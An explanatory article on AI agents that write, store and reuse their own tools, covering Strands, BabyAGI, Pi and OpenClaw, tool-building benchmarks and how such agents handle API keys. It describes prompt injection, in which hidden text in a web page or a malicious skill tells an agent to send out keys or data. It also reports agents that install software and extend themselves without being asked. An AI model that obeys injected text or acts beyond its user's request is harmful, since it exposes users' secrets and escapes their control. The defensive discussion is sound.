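# AI agents that write their own tools, and how they ask for and handle credentials

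## What is an agent that writes its own tools?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as searching the web or reading a file. The software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. Developers call these actions tools, and in most agents people write all of them in advance. Some agents can also write new tools, load them and keep them for later tasks. Many of these new tools connect to outside services, and most of those services require a key, password or other secret.

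### How an agent works

A language model produces text and nothing else. It can describe sending an email, but a separate piece of code has to send it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out the division of labour, which runs roughly like this:

1. The software sends the model the user's message together with a list of available tools. All of this sits in the context window, the text that the model can read at a given moment.
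2. The model replies with an answer or with a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs.
3. If the reply is a request, the software runs the tool.
4. The software adds the tool's output to the context window and calls the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, or stops for some other reason such as a length limit.

A tool, then, is a piece of code with a name, a description and a list of inputs. The model reads those three things and never the code itself. Here is a weather tool from Anthropic's *Define tools* as the model sees it:

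| Part | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Name | get_weather |
| Description | Get the current weather in a given location |
| Inputs | location (text, required), for example a city and state; unit (optional), either celsius or fahrenheit |

A program behind this definition contacts a weather service. The model gets the definition before the call and the program's output after it. The definition reaches the model as ordinary text in its prompt, so the wording matters. Anthropic calls the description by far the most important factor in how well a tool performs and recommends at least three or four sentences.

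Tool definitions also take up room. Many agents now get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs called servers supply tools and data to AI applications. According to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an agent connected to thousands of tools may have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before it reaches the user's request. Developers disagree about how many tools an agent should have. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, found built-in sets ranging from a single tool to more than a hundred. The single tool was a shell, which runs any command a person could type into a terminal and so is enough for an agent to write and run its own programs.

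### Fixed tools, throwaway code and kept tools

Suppose a user hands an agent an invoice in euros and wants the total in yen at today's rate.

An agent with a fixed tool set can call only the tools its developers supplied. If they supplied get_weather but nothing for exchange rates, the agent can report that it can't look up a rate, or it can guess from what the model learned in training. *DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024) represents such a tool set as a finite list, A = {a₁, …, aₙ}. At every step the agent picks one tool from the list, and a person has to add any new ones.

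An agent that can run code can get around the gap by writing a short script that fetches the rate, does the multiplication and reports the total. It then discards the script, and when a second invoice arrives it writes much the same one again. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* that coding agents typically behave this way. Their agents answer questions over a data lake, a large and untidy store of tables and files, and without some way to keep code they discard every parser and cleaning script as soon as a question ends. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of computer tasks, an agent running the model GPT-5.6 Sol created 776 executable files and ran only 192 of them, about a quarter, more than once.

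A self-extending agent keeps the code. It gives the currency script a name, a description and a list of inputs, and the software registers the script by adding it to the tools that the model can call. The agent can then handle the second invoice with one call. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, the list A now grows, because the agent can add any function it writes, and later functions can build on earlier ones. The stored functions make up the agent's tool library.

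An agent is self-extending, rather than merely able to write code, if the tools it writes remain in use after the task ends. Live-SWE-agent, described in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), is one borderline case. It makes real tools for editing and search while it repairs a piece of software, but mostly reuses them in later steps of the same repair, so a new repair gains little from them. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar boundary, requiring a change that comes from the agent's own experience and has a lasting effect on how it acts. Its category is wider because it also includes agents that retrain their model or revise their memory.

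Published systems also differ in when tools can be added to the library. Nguyen and colleagues let their agent collect functions on one set of problems, then froze the collection before testing it on another. Yang and colleagues also froze their library, and had separate agents write the tools, so the agent answering questions only used them. Freezing the library makes for a cleaner experiment, but it means these tests did not measure an agent whose tools keep changing while people rely on it.

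Software can register a new tool without a programmer's help only if every tool follows the same fixed form, called a template. In DynaSaur, the template is a Python function with a short note on its purpose. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse system at Amazon with a stricter template. Every tool in that system takes a warehouse, a time and some context, and returns true, false or "no data" with supporting detail.

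Agents can also save what they have worked out as a skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. In the open format called Agent Skills, which Anthropic originally developed, the folder must contain a file named SKILL.md. The agent loads only the skill's name and description at the start, reads the full instructions when a task matches, and runs or opens the other files as needed. A skill explains a procedure, while a tool is something the model can call directly. The two are often combined. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) describes how staff noticed that Claude kept writing the same script to apply company styling to slides, and asked it to save the script as a tool for itself. The skill's instructions now point to that file.

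The vocabulary is not settled. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) reviewed 124 papers and found "skill" used for at least six different things, including plain code functions and small add-ons to a model's weights.

### Why developers want this

The case for self-extending agents starts from the difficulty of writing every action in advance. A developer can do this for a simulated world with a dozen possible moves, but an assistant that works with real files, websites and company databases will eventually meet a format or service that nobody planned for. Nguyen and colleagues argue that listing and building every possible action for these settings takes too much work to be practical.

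Writing new code each time solves that problem, but it is slow. Yang and colleagues give the example of an analyst who asks which metropolitan area accounts for the largest share of its state's fraud reports. The answer is in 52 files with irregular headers, among thousands of others. An agent that opens and cleans them one at a time uses up its limit of 30 steps, and it has to start over for the next question about the same files.

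It is also error-prone. The Amazon agent diagnoses alarms on warehouse equipment by following a written procedure with 44 decision points. In the earlier version, a helper agent wrote new database queries at each decision point it reached, which took 10 to 20 model calls each time. It sometimes picked a metric that resembled the right one, or computed a total where the procedure called for a check on each machine. Kujanpää and colleagues replaced this with tools that a separate pipeline had written and tested before deployment. The median time per alarm fell by 42 percent. On 1,500 past alarms, error rates fell from 2.8 to 1.8 percent with one model and from 1.7 to 0.8 percent with another. The agent was already right most of the time, so the speed is probably the bigger gain.

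A warehouse that runs the same 44 checks all day is also about the most favorable setting for kept tools. Office work is more varied. On office tasks where agents used tools they had made, *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found no detectable gain in average score over agents that had only a shell. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that adding new tools to a library without validation and documentation can make an agent more brittle.

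### Keys, passwords and tokens

A credential is any secret that proves the right to use a service. A familiar example is a password, which a person types to get into an account. It generally gives access to everything in that account.

Programs more often use an API key. API stands for application programming interface, the part of a service meant for software instead of people. To get exchange rates, for instance, a developer might sign up on a provider's website and receive a key, which is a long string of letters and digits. The developer's program sends the key with every request. The provider looks up which account the key belongs to, answers the request, and counts it toward that account's limit or bill.

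To get an OAuth token, a program sends the user to the service's own login page, where the user signs in and approves specific permissions, such as reading a calendar but not changing it. The service then gives the program a token that covers those permissions, often for a limited time. The program never handles the password, and the user can usually withdraw the token later without changing the password.

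Anyone who copies an API key can usually use it, because the service checks only the key, not who is sending it. The common kind of OAuth token, called a bearer token, works the same way. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that any party holding one can use it without further cryptographic proof, so these tokens need protection in storage and in transit. Some providers limit a key to certain network addresses or operations, which makes a stolen copy less useful. A provider can also cancel a leaked key, but somebody has to notice the leak first.

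### Where secrets sit and what can reach them

Programmers try not to write keys into their code, since code gets copied and shared. They often use an environment variable instead, which is a named value that the operating system holds and programs running there can read. Deno's tutorial *Anthropic tool use*, for example, has the reader set ANTHROPIC_API_KEY before starting the program. This keeps the key out of the code, but any other program running in the same environment can generally read it too, including a script an agent has just written.

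A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what running code can read, change or reach. Agents that run their own code need one because nobody has checked that code beforehand. For example, Claude runs skills on Anthropic's servers in an isolated container with no network access, according to Agno's *Claude Agent Skills*. This prevents a script from sending a key to a stranger, but also from looking up an exchange rate online.

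Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Developers can apply it to each of an agent's tools separately. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes agents whose settings allow a tool outright, require a person's approval for each use, or forbid it. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for physics laboratories, which sorts tools into safe, unsafe and dangerous. In live use, a scientist must approve any command that changes an instrument's settings.

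Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It works because a user's request, a web page and a tool's output all reach the model as text in the same context window. A line hidden in a web page can therefore instruct an agent to send its keys to some address, and the model may comply. Skills carry the same risk, because an agent reads a skill in order to follow it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* warns that a malicious skill could direct Claude to send data out, and advises users to audit any skill from a source they don't fully trust.

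### Why new tools keep needing new credentials

Some tools need no credential. The slide-styling script edits a file already on the machine, and a tool that searches a local data lake can work without contacting an outside service. A tool that does contact one usually needs a credential. The agent with the euro invoice may write a correct currency tool and still get an error, because the provider accepts only requests that include a key.

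With a fixed tool set, developers can arrange credentials before release. They know which services the tools use, so they open the accounts, store the keys and write code that fetches them, and the model never sees any of it. Developers of a self-extending agent can't prepare this way because they don't know which tools it will write. The agent will keep needing new credentials as it adds tools for new services, and the need may arise halfway through a task, for a service where the user has no account yet. The model also writes the code that has to find and use each new key.

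## How does an agent turn a template into a working tool?

An agent makes a new tool with tools it already has. It needs one that saves text as a file, one that loads the file and, in practice, one that runs commands. Once somebody notices that an ability is missing, the model writes code that follows the template and saves it, and the software loads the result. The agent then tests the new tool, repairs it if it fails, uses it for the task and keeps it for later. Three published systems, Strands Agents, BabyAGI and Pi, work this way, though their developers concentrated on different steps.

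Suppose again that a user has an invoice in euros and wants the total in yen, and that the agent has no tool for exchange rates.

### Strands: three tools that make other tools

The documentation of Strands Agents, an open-source framework for building agents, includes an example of what its developers call meta-tooling: the agent creates new tools while it is running. It starts with three:

- **editor** creates and changes files. It can replace an exact piece of text, insert code at a given place and undo a change from a backup.
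- **load_tool** takes the path of a Python file and adds the tool inside it to the registry, the software's list of tools that the model can call.
- **shell** runs commands, which helps the agent find out why a new tool won't load or run.

The developers also wrote a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation. It contains a naming rule, the template, and guidance on distinguishing requests for a new tool from requests to use an existing one.

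In the published sample run, a user asks for a tool that counts characters in text. Extra instructions sent with the request tell the model to load the tool after creating it and to handle every step alone, including the naming. The model checks which numbers earlier tools have taken, writes a file named custom_tool_0.py, loads it and reports that the tool is ready. The user supplies a sentence to count only after that. In this example, the user recognizes the need for a tool, so someone with a euro invoice would first ask for a currency tool and then ask the agent to use it.

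### The template, field by field

The file for the currency tool might look like this. The format comes from Strands, but the contents are illustrative, and fetch_rate stands in for the few lines that contact the exchange-rate service.

```python
import os

TOOL_SPEC = {
    "name": "custom_tool_0",
    "description": "Converts an amount of money to another currency at today's rate.",
    "inputSchema": {"json": {
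        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
            "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount to convert"},
            "source": {"type": "string", "description": "Currency code, such as EUR"},
            "target": {"type": "string", "description": "Currency code, such as JPY"}
        },
        "required": ["amount", "source", "target"]
    }}
}

def custom_tool_0(tool_use, **kwargs):
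    given = tool_use["input"]
    key = os.environ.get("RATES_API_KEY")
    if key is None:
        status, text = "error", "No key found for the exchange-rate service."
    else:
        rate = fetch_rate(given["source"], given["target"], key)
        status, text = "success", f"{given['amount'] * rate:.0f} {given['target']}"
    return {"toolUseId": tool_use["toolUseId"],
            "status": status,
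            "content": [{"text": text}]}
```

The model reads the upper half, TOOL_SPEC. Strands Agents allows a **name** of up to 64 letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. It replaces any other name with INVALID_TOOL_NAME, and the model can no longer refer to the original. The numbering rule in the meta-tooling example produces valid names, but names like custom_tool_0 don't describe what the tool does, so the model has to rely on the **description** to decide when to use it.

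The `inputSchema` lists the inputs in JSON Schema, a common notation for describing structured data. `"type": "object"` means that the inputs arrive as a set of named values. The `properties` field gives each input's type and a short explanation, and `required` lists the inputs the model must provide.

The lower half is the function that runs when the model calls the tool, and it must have the same name as the specification. It receives `tool_use`, which holds the model's inputs and an identifier, `toolUseId`. A model can call several tools in one reply, and Strands runs them at the same time by default, so the function returns the same identifier with its result to let the software match each result to its call. The function also returns a `status`, which is either success or error, and `content`, which holds the text or data returned to the model.

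If the currency tool finds no key, it returns a plain-language error about the missing key, which the model can use to decide what to do next. But TOOL_SPEC has no field for credentials, so the software that loads this file can't detect that the tool needs a key. Unless the model mentions the key in the description, the need for it becomes apparent only when the function runs.

### Why the software can load code it has never seen

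When a programmer adds a function to an ordinary program, they must also change other code to call it with the right inputs and handle the result. A shared template makes that second change unnecessary. The loader looks in the file for a variable named TOOL_SPEC and a function with the matching name. The software passes the specification to the model and keeps the function ready. When the model calls the tool, the inputs and result follow a fixed format, whether the function counts characters or converts yen.

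The loader also checks the file. According to Strands Agents' *strands.tools.registry*, reloading a tool produces an error if the file is missing, Python can't import it, the specification is invalid or a required part is absent. The agent can read the error, correct the file and load it again.

These checks concern only the form of the file. A converter that divides by the exchange rate instead of multiplying would pass them all, and so would a tool that sends a copy of the invoice to a stranger.

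When Python imports a file, it runs all the code at the top level, before anyone has called the function inside. In Strands Agents, that code runs with the permissions of the program that hosts the agent, so it can generally read and change whatever that program can. Strands also has an option that loads every tool in a folder named tools and reloads any file that changes. The documentation warns that with this option on, the agent will execute any Python file that someone puts in the folder. An earlier version of the Strands *Tools Overview* described the option as on by default, but the developers have since made it off by default.

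### Testing and repair

Testing is the weakest part of the Strands example. In the sample run, the user asks the new tool to count the characters in "Hello, Strands! How are you today?" The documentation reports 35 characters, including four punctuation marks, but the sentence has 34, including three punctuation marks. The published code would count it correctly, so either the model passed the tool a slightly different text or the figures in the documentation didn't come from the tool. Nothing in the example caught the difference. Strands Agents lists automated testing and version control as things a developer could add.

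AWS's *Building Self-Extending CLI Tools with Strands Agent* describes CLI Creator, which turns a written description into a command-line program that can then write further tools for itself. As CLI Creator generates the original commands, it checks that each one is valid Python, contains the marker that registers it as a command, and has no empty error handler. If a check fails, the software sends the specific error back to the model, which gets up to three attempts. In AWS's walkthrough, a command for finding unused storage failed because the marker was missing, then passed on the second attempt.

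These checks catch common slips, and AWS considers them much more reliable than prompt instructions alone, though it gives no figures. The first compiles the code without running it, and the second only looks for the text "@cli.command" somewhere in the model's reply, so neither shows that the tool works.

The user has to check whether a tool does the right thing. In the walkthrough, the user asks for a report that ranks storage buckets (containers for files on Amazon's servers) by cost, then asks for a version that leaves out the empty ones. The program saves the old version in git, a system that records changes to files, and writes the new one. The report now lists 22 buckets instead of 26. The user can compare the two versions line by line and, if the new one is worse, restore the old one with one command.

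This works well when a person can recognize a wrong answer. If the currency tool divided by the rate instead of multiplying, a €1,000 invoice would come out at a few yen, and most people would see the mistake at once. But if it used last week's rate, the total would be believable, and the user would probably accept it.

Tools that need credentials are also harder to test. An agent can run a character counter as soon as it has written it. It can test parts of the currency tool with an invented rate, but it needs a working key to find out whether the exchange-rate service accepts its requests. Until it has one, the agent may be keeping a tool that has never fetched a real rate.

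### BabyAGI: functions in a database

BabyAGI is an experimental project by Yohei Nakajima of the investment firm Untapped Capital, who discussed it in Every's *Transcript of ‘Building AI That Builds Itself’* (2024). The documentation of BabyAGI's current form starts from the idea that the best route to a general agent is to build the simplest thing that can build itself. In this case that is a database of functions. Each entry holds the code along with a few fields about it, and the currency tool might fill them in like this:

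| Field | What it holds | Entry for a function named convert_invoice |
|---|---|---|
| imports | Outside software libraries that the function uses | requests, a library for contacting web services |
| dependencies | Other functions in the database that it calls | read_invoice_total |
| key_dependencies | Names of the secret keys it needs | exchange_rate_api_key |
| description | What the function does | Converts an invoice total to another currency at today's rate |

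The dependencies field lets one function use another. When someone runs convert_invoice, the framework looks up read_invoice_total and loads it too. A programmer can set up triggers, which run a function automatically after some event. For example, a trigger can have a model write a description whenever a function is added to the database. Nakajima warns that triggers need careful management because they can set each other off in a loop. The framework logs each call with its inputs, outputs, running time and any errors.

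The key_dependencies field, which the Strands template lacks, lists the names of the keys a function needs. The user stores the keys themselves separately, through a short command or BabyAGI's web dashboard. Because the names are recorded before the function runs, software could compare them with the stored keys and ask for a missing one in advance.

The field's accuracy depends on whoever fills it in, though. BabyAGI's documentation illustrates it with a function that calculates the volume of a cylinder and lists an OpenAI key as a requirement, even though the function just multiplies an area by a height and doesn't need a key. The example is meant to show every field at once, but a model that learned the format from it could easily declare keys that its functions don't need.

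Two draft features let BabyAGI write its own functions. The first, process_user_input, takes a request in ordinary language and decides whether an existing function will do. If none will, it splits the job into small reusable parts, writes a function for each and combines them into a final one. Nakajima's example is a request to get the day's score from ESPN and email it to someone. For the invoice, the parts might be a function that reads the total, one that fetches the rate and one that multiplies. All three should still be useful when a dollar invoice arrives the next day. The user asks only for the result, and the software works out whether it needs a new tool.

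The second feature, self_build, creates tools before the user asks for them. The user describes a kind of person and gives a number, for example "A sales person at an enterprise SaaS company" and 3. The model invents three tasks that such a person might give an assistant and passes each one to process_user_input, which writes any missing functions. For an accountant at an importing company, it might well write a currency converter. The tool would be ready in advance, but it would be based on the model's guess about what someone will want, and it might depend on a service where the user has no account.

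BabyAGI's documentation calls the generated code minimal and says it may need improvement. It also warns that the drafts are experimental, may not work as intended and need significant work, and advises using them with caution. Nakajima was maintaining the project alone on nights and weekends. BabyAGI is useful as a clear design for storing functions, but it offers no evidence that agents fill such a database with good functions.

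### Pi, the coding agent inside OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an agent to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It spread rapidly in January 2026, partly under its earlier names, ClawdBot and MoltBot. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several of these agents. Its *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw* describes how they differ from ordinary chatbots. Each agent has its own workspace, files and written memory on a computer that stays on. The software also wakes the agent about every half hour to check for things to do, even if nobody has sent a message.

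OpenClaw writes and runs code through Pi, a small agent by Mario Zechner. *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) lists Pi's four basic tools, which are for reading files, writing files, editing files and running shell commands. The tool definitions and system prompt together total less than 1,000 tokens. Zechner deliberately left out permission prompts, arguing that once an agent can write code, run it and reach the network, checks on individual commands give little protection.

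Strands puts its template in the system prompt, where the model reads it every time. Pi's system prompt instead gives the location of Pi's documentation, which the agent opens when a user asks for a change to Pi. This keeps the prompt short and lets the agent learn to write many kinds of additions without a template in the prompt for each.

Pi calls its additions extensions, and Pi's *Extensions* lists what a tool inside one must contain. The parts closely resemble those in Strands: a name, a description for the model, a list of inputs with their types, and a function named execute. A Strands function reports failure by returning a result marked as an error, while a Pi function usually stops with an exception, which Pi turns into an error for the model. Pi, like Strands, has no required field for keys.

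If the user asks Pi for a currency tool, the agent can read the documentation, save a file named currency.ts in the extensions folder, reload, try the tool and fix what fails. Armin Ronacher's essay *Pi* (2026) describes how the agent repeats this cycle until the extension works, without needing a restart. Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask and is a friend of both Zechner and Steinberger, uses Pi for almost all coding work. Conversations in Pi can also branch, so the agent can repair a broken tool on a side branch. The user can then return to where the invoice work stopped, with only a summary of the repair added to the context window.

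Changing tools in the middle of a conversation is hard. Most model providers expect the full tool list at the start of a session, and they keep a processed copy of that opening text to save time and money. Changing the list can make the saved copy useless. It can also confuse the model, as Ronacher points out, because the results of earlier calls are still in the conversation. If the first version of the currency tool returned a bare number and the second adds a currency code, the model has to work out why the results differ. Pi now records the original tool list at the start and adds each change later in the conversation, although with some providers it still has to send everything again.

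A Pi user may not need a registered tool at all. Zechner prefers ordinary scripts, each with a short instruction file that the agent reads when it needs the script. By Zechner's count, a popular MCP server for controlling a web browser adds 21 tools and 13,700 tokens to every session, whether or not the agent uses them. Ronacher takes a similar approach. When the essay appeared, Ronacher's only extra tool was a to-do list, and most of the other additions were skills or interface changes. For an occasional invoice, a script and a few lines of instructions would do the same job as a registered tool without taking up context the rest of the time.

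### Ask for it or download it?

Like most software, Pi can be extended with add-ons that other people have written, but Ronacher argues that users should normally ask the agent to extend itself, so that the result fits the person who asked for it. Pi wrote all the extensions that the essay describes, following Ronacher's specifications. A user can still point the agent at someone else's extension and ask for something similar with certain changes. The agent can also maintain the extensions it has written, and the user can discard them when they are no longer useful. Ronacher replaced a set of browser-automation programs with one skill that the agent wrote, and says the old programs weren't bad, just less natural to work with.

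This is a convincing account of how one expert works. Ronacher has decades of experience in specifying software and can read the code the agent writes. Someone who can't read TypeScript, the language of Pi's extensions, gets an equally customized tool but has no good way to spot mistakes in it. People who give up shared software also lose shared bug fixes. Everyone who updates a popular currency extension gets its latest fixes, while users who each have their own version have to find the bugs alone.

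Writing an extension locally avoids the risk of downloading a malicious one. That could do a great deal of harm, because extensions run inside Pi with all of its permissions and can read files, credentials and past conversations. But according to Pi's safety guide, users should also treat code from the model as untrusted, because of prompt injection. A user who asks for a currency tool is trusting both the model and whatever it read before writing the tool.

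OpenClaw agents go further and sometimes extend themselves without being asked. Bau Lab reports that when its agents needed email, they installed a program that connects to Proton Mail, configured it and wrote down the steps for later. When a restart removed some software that their browser needed, they reinstalled it and wrote a startup script to prevent a repeat. These anecdotes come from an enthusiastic web page that the agents apparently helped to build, and it gives no count of failed attempts. The agents it describes carried out nearly all of the eight steps alone, including noticing the need, but they were mostly installing and connecting existing programs, which is easier than writing a tool from nothing.

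### Where the tools stay and who approves them

| System | Storage | After the session ends | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands meta-tooling example | A numbered Python file | The file stays, but a new session has to load it again | The shell tool and some others ask for consent by default |
| CLI Creator | A Python file in a tools folder, with its history in git | Every later command loads it | The user confirms the plan for the original program; later tools load automatically |
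| BabyAGI | An entry in the function database | The entry stays available for reuse | The published instructions include no approval step; users can inspect functions in the dashboard |
| Pi | An extension file in the user's own folder or a project's folder | Pi loads it at the next start | No approval for each action; Pi asks before loading extensions from an untrusted project |

An agent can reuse a saved tool only if it has a way to find it. The Strands example starts each session with the same three tools, and in the sample run the agent looks at older files only to find the next free number. An agent that had already written a currency converter could easily write another in a later session. CLI Creator avoids this by scanning the tools folder every time a command runs, and BabyAGI avoids it by searching its database before writing anything new.

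Strands prompts for consent by kind of action. According to Strands Agents, the tools that require consent include those that run shell commands, write files and execute Python, and a single setting turns off all of these prompts. A user who approves saving custom_tool_0.py has agreed to save a file, not to everything the tool will do once the model starts calling it.

Pi asks whether to trust a project folder before it loads any extensions from it. Before version 0.79.0, as Corgea's *Pi Agent* explains, Pi loaded these extensions without asking, so starting Pi in a stranger's project could run the stranger's code. Pi can save the user's answer for the folder and everything inside it. If the agent later writes a currency tool into a folder the user has already trusted, the saved answer covers the new file too. Pi doesn't ask about the user's own extensions folder, which holds tools for use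 in every project. An extension in that folder can also answer the trust question for the user, and Pi accepts the first yes or no that such an extension returns.

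## How good are agents at building tools, and what do they gain?

Strands, BabyAGI and Pi come with demonstrations but hardly any measurements. Studies measuring tool-making agents since 2023 give a rough picture of how well they do. Current models can usually produce a tool that runs, and they get its logic right far more often when they can test it on real data and fix it. When a model writes skills for itself before starting a job, the skills often don't help and sometimes do harm.

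### Early systems, 2023 and 2024

Voyager (2023) was an agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed a goal, wrote code to reach it and, if the code worked, stored it in a library as a tool for later. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) points out that GPT-4 already knew the basics of the game from its training, for example that zombies drop rotten flesh. It therefore seldom had to discover what its tools should do.

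LATM, from the same year, used a strong model to make tools for a cheaper one. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the tool-making model received three solved examples of a simple task, such as sorting words, then wrote a function and checked it on three more. The function handled all other problems of that type, so the expensive model was needed only once per type. CREATOR, also from 2023, had models write tools for mathematics problems. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes these tools as ephemeral because CREATOR didn't keep them.

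DynaSaur (2024) applied the idea to a much wider range of tasks, including ones involving web pages, spreadsheets, images and sound. At each step the agent calls a Python function it already has or, if none will do, defines a new one and runs it. If the new function runs without an error, the software saves it. The prompt lists only the functions that people wrote, since a growing library would eventually overflow the context window. One of those functions lets the agent search the library by describing what it needs, and returns the ten saved functions with the closest descriptions.

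In one test question, the agent had to follow a path across a map drawn in colored spreadsheet cells. The human-written file reader it was given dropped the colors. A version of the agent that couldn't write functions kept calling the reader until it ran out of steps. DynaSaur opened the file with a different Python library, wrote a function to move around the map and got the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the gain on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These are historical figures, from GPT-4o:

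| What the agent could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Tools written by people | 35.15% |
| The same, plus functions it wrote during the question | 38.79% |
| The same, plus functions saved from 200 other questions | 41.82% |

On the 165-question set, those scores equal 58, 64 and 69 right answers. Letting the agent write functions added six, and letting it keep them added five more. These gains are encouraging but too small to support a strong conclusion. The human-written tools mattered more. Without them or any ability to write code, the agent scored 21.82 percent.

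*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that other library-building systems reused their tools much less than researchers had assumed. Those systems' gains came largely from the model correcting its own mistakes.

### Building tools from a description

If a tool-making agent fails a task, the final answer doesn't reveal whether it built a bad tool or used a good one badly. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, designed a benchmark in March 2026 to tell these apart. A model receives a written description of what a set of tools should do, without their names, inputs or code. It has to design the interface and then write a working MCP server. The benchmark draws on 86 existing servers with 508 tools, which serve as the reference, and it scores the model's version in stages:

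- **Running.** The server has to start and return a readable list of its tools.
- **Interface.** The software compares the names and inputs with those of the reference tools. A currency converter with no input for the target currency would lose points here.
- **Logic.** Tests run each tool on inputs with known outputs. A stricter set adds unusual and invalid inputs.
- **Usefulness.** A fixed smaller model, Qwen3-14B, attempts tasks with the new tools and again with the reference tools, and another model judges both attempts. Since the same model uses both sets, the difference should come from the tools.

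Xia and colleagues tested fourteen models from six developers. Each model first wrote everything in a single pass, then worked in a loop of up to ten steps in which it could run its code in a sandbox and repair it. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, with the single pass on the left of each arrow and the repair loop on the right.

| Model | Running | Interface | Logic, strict tests | Usefulness |
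|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.76 → 0.94 | 0.69 → 0.87 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.37 → 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.14 → 0.98 | 0.12 → 0.91 | 0.04 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.01 → 0.82 | 0.00 → 0.18 | 0.01 → 0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 → 0.97 | 0.32 → 0.72 | 0.11 → 0.21 | 0.29 → 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.00 → 0.33 | 0.00 → 0.29 | 0.00 → 0.06 | 0.00 → 0.18 |

Repair makes a server far more likely to run. Claude Haiku 3.5 went from almost never producing a server that ran to nearly always producing one. The logic scores rose too, but no model got much above a quarter on the strict tests. A likely reason is that the model can use the error message from a crash to fix the code, but gets no such message when a tool returns a plausible wrong answer.

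The exact scores above may not be reliable. They come from the main table of *Tool-Genesis*, but the paper's text gives different figures for several models. The logic tests also measure how closely an output resembles the expected one, with half the credit for having the same fields and half for similar wording, so a converter that returned the right fields with the wrong amount could still score quite well. The published formula for usefulness gives zero whenever the reference tools work perfectly, which can't be intended, so the usefulness scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how many tasks the models would solve.

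Xia and colleagues also excluded every server that required an outside key, so that the benchmark's tests could run safely on their own. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but the scores cover only the easier part of the problem. A model building the currency converter would also have to work out that it needs a key, find one and handle a refusal from the service.

All of these models are now old, and later benchmarks use newer ones and set larger tasks. *MCPGen* (September 2026) tests whether a newly written tool fits the data formats and dependencies of the steps around it in a longer process. *AppSci-Bench* (November 2026) has models build entire agents from incomplete requirements and write their own tests. Its seven models include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. The weakest, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT OSS 120B, couldn't reliably build and deploy an agent and scored zero.

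### Amazon's tools, built before the work starts

Tool-building went much better on a narrower job, the warehouse system at Amazon, where stored tools made the agent both faster and more accurate. Kujanpää and colleagues built one tool for each decision point in the written procedure, in roughly this order:

1. An agent works through three past cases against the live data, writing queries as it goes. The record of this work captures details that the procedure leaves out, such as field names and missing values.
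2. A model reads the procedure and the record and writes a tool.
3. Software runs the tool on cases with known answers, at least a hundred for each decision point.
4. If any fail, a model diagnoses the failures and the tool-maker rewrites the tool, for up to three rounds. The system keeps the best version.

Kujanpää and colleagues then tested each tool on unseen cases and counted it as a success only if it passed them all. With the written procedure alone, the model GLM-4.7 succeeded 75.7 percent of the time. Adding the record of real data raised that to 84.9 percent, adding the repair loop instead raised it to 89.3 percent, and adding both raised it to 94.5 percent. In the library that Amazon deployed, 42 of the 44 tools passed every case.

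Most of the remaining failures came from gaps in the procedure or in the known cases. For example, one step didn't make clear which period to average over. A stronger model wouldn't necessarily have helped there, since somebody had to decide what the procedure meant. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.6, adding examples of the missing cases and clarifying the procedure brought the success rate to 99.9 percent.

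These figures can't be compared directly with those from *Tool-Genesis*, but the different settings help explain the large gap. Amazon's tool-maker didn't have to design an interface, because the template fixed it, and it could look at the real data. Known answers mattered less than one might expect, since a variant without them still reached 91.6 percent.

Building tools ahead of time also means that a large, slow model can write them once, using about 800,000 tokens for the whole library, and smaller, faster models can use them on every alarm. LATM divides the work in much the same way. Because the tools return short answers, the main agent could also call them directly instead of through a helper agent. In a controlled test, that change alone cut the median time by a further 62 percent.

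An agent that writes a tool during a live task has a user waiting and often only one example, the task itself. Shen and colleagues built such a system, called UCT. When its agent needs a tool that doesn't exist, it fills in a request that starts a separate loop. The model writes the code and a test for it, a sandbox runs the test, and a second model reviews the result. The loop repeats until the tool passes both the test and the review, and the agent then returns to the problem with the tool. Shen and colleagues report gains of 20.86 and 23.04 percent on mathematical and scientific reasoning. However, they had removed questions that a model could answer without tools, so the gains apply to problems where tools are most likely to help. The test can also miss errors, because a model that misinterprets the problem can write a wrong tool and a matching wrong test.

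At Amazon, a new version of a tool also has to pass the unseen cases and a manual review before it goes live. If a tool raises an error in use, the agent writes code for that step instead. The software records each tool's version, inputs and outputs, and a monitoring agent reads these logs. In one case, the monitoring agent noticed that a data source had switched from percentages to decimals without warning, so that 75 became 0.75. A stored currency converter could have the same problem if its provider changed the format of its rates.

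### Skills that models write for themselves

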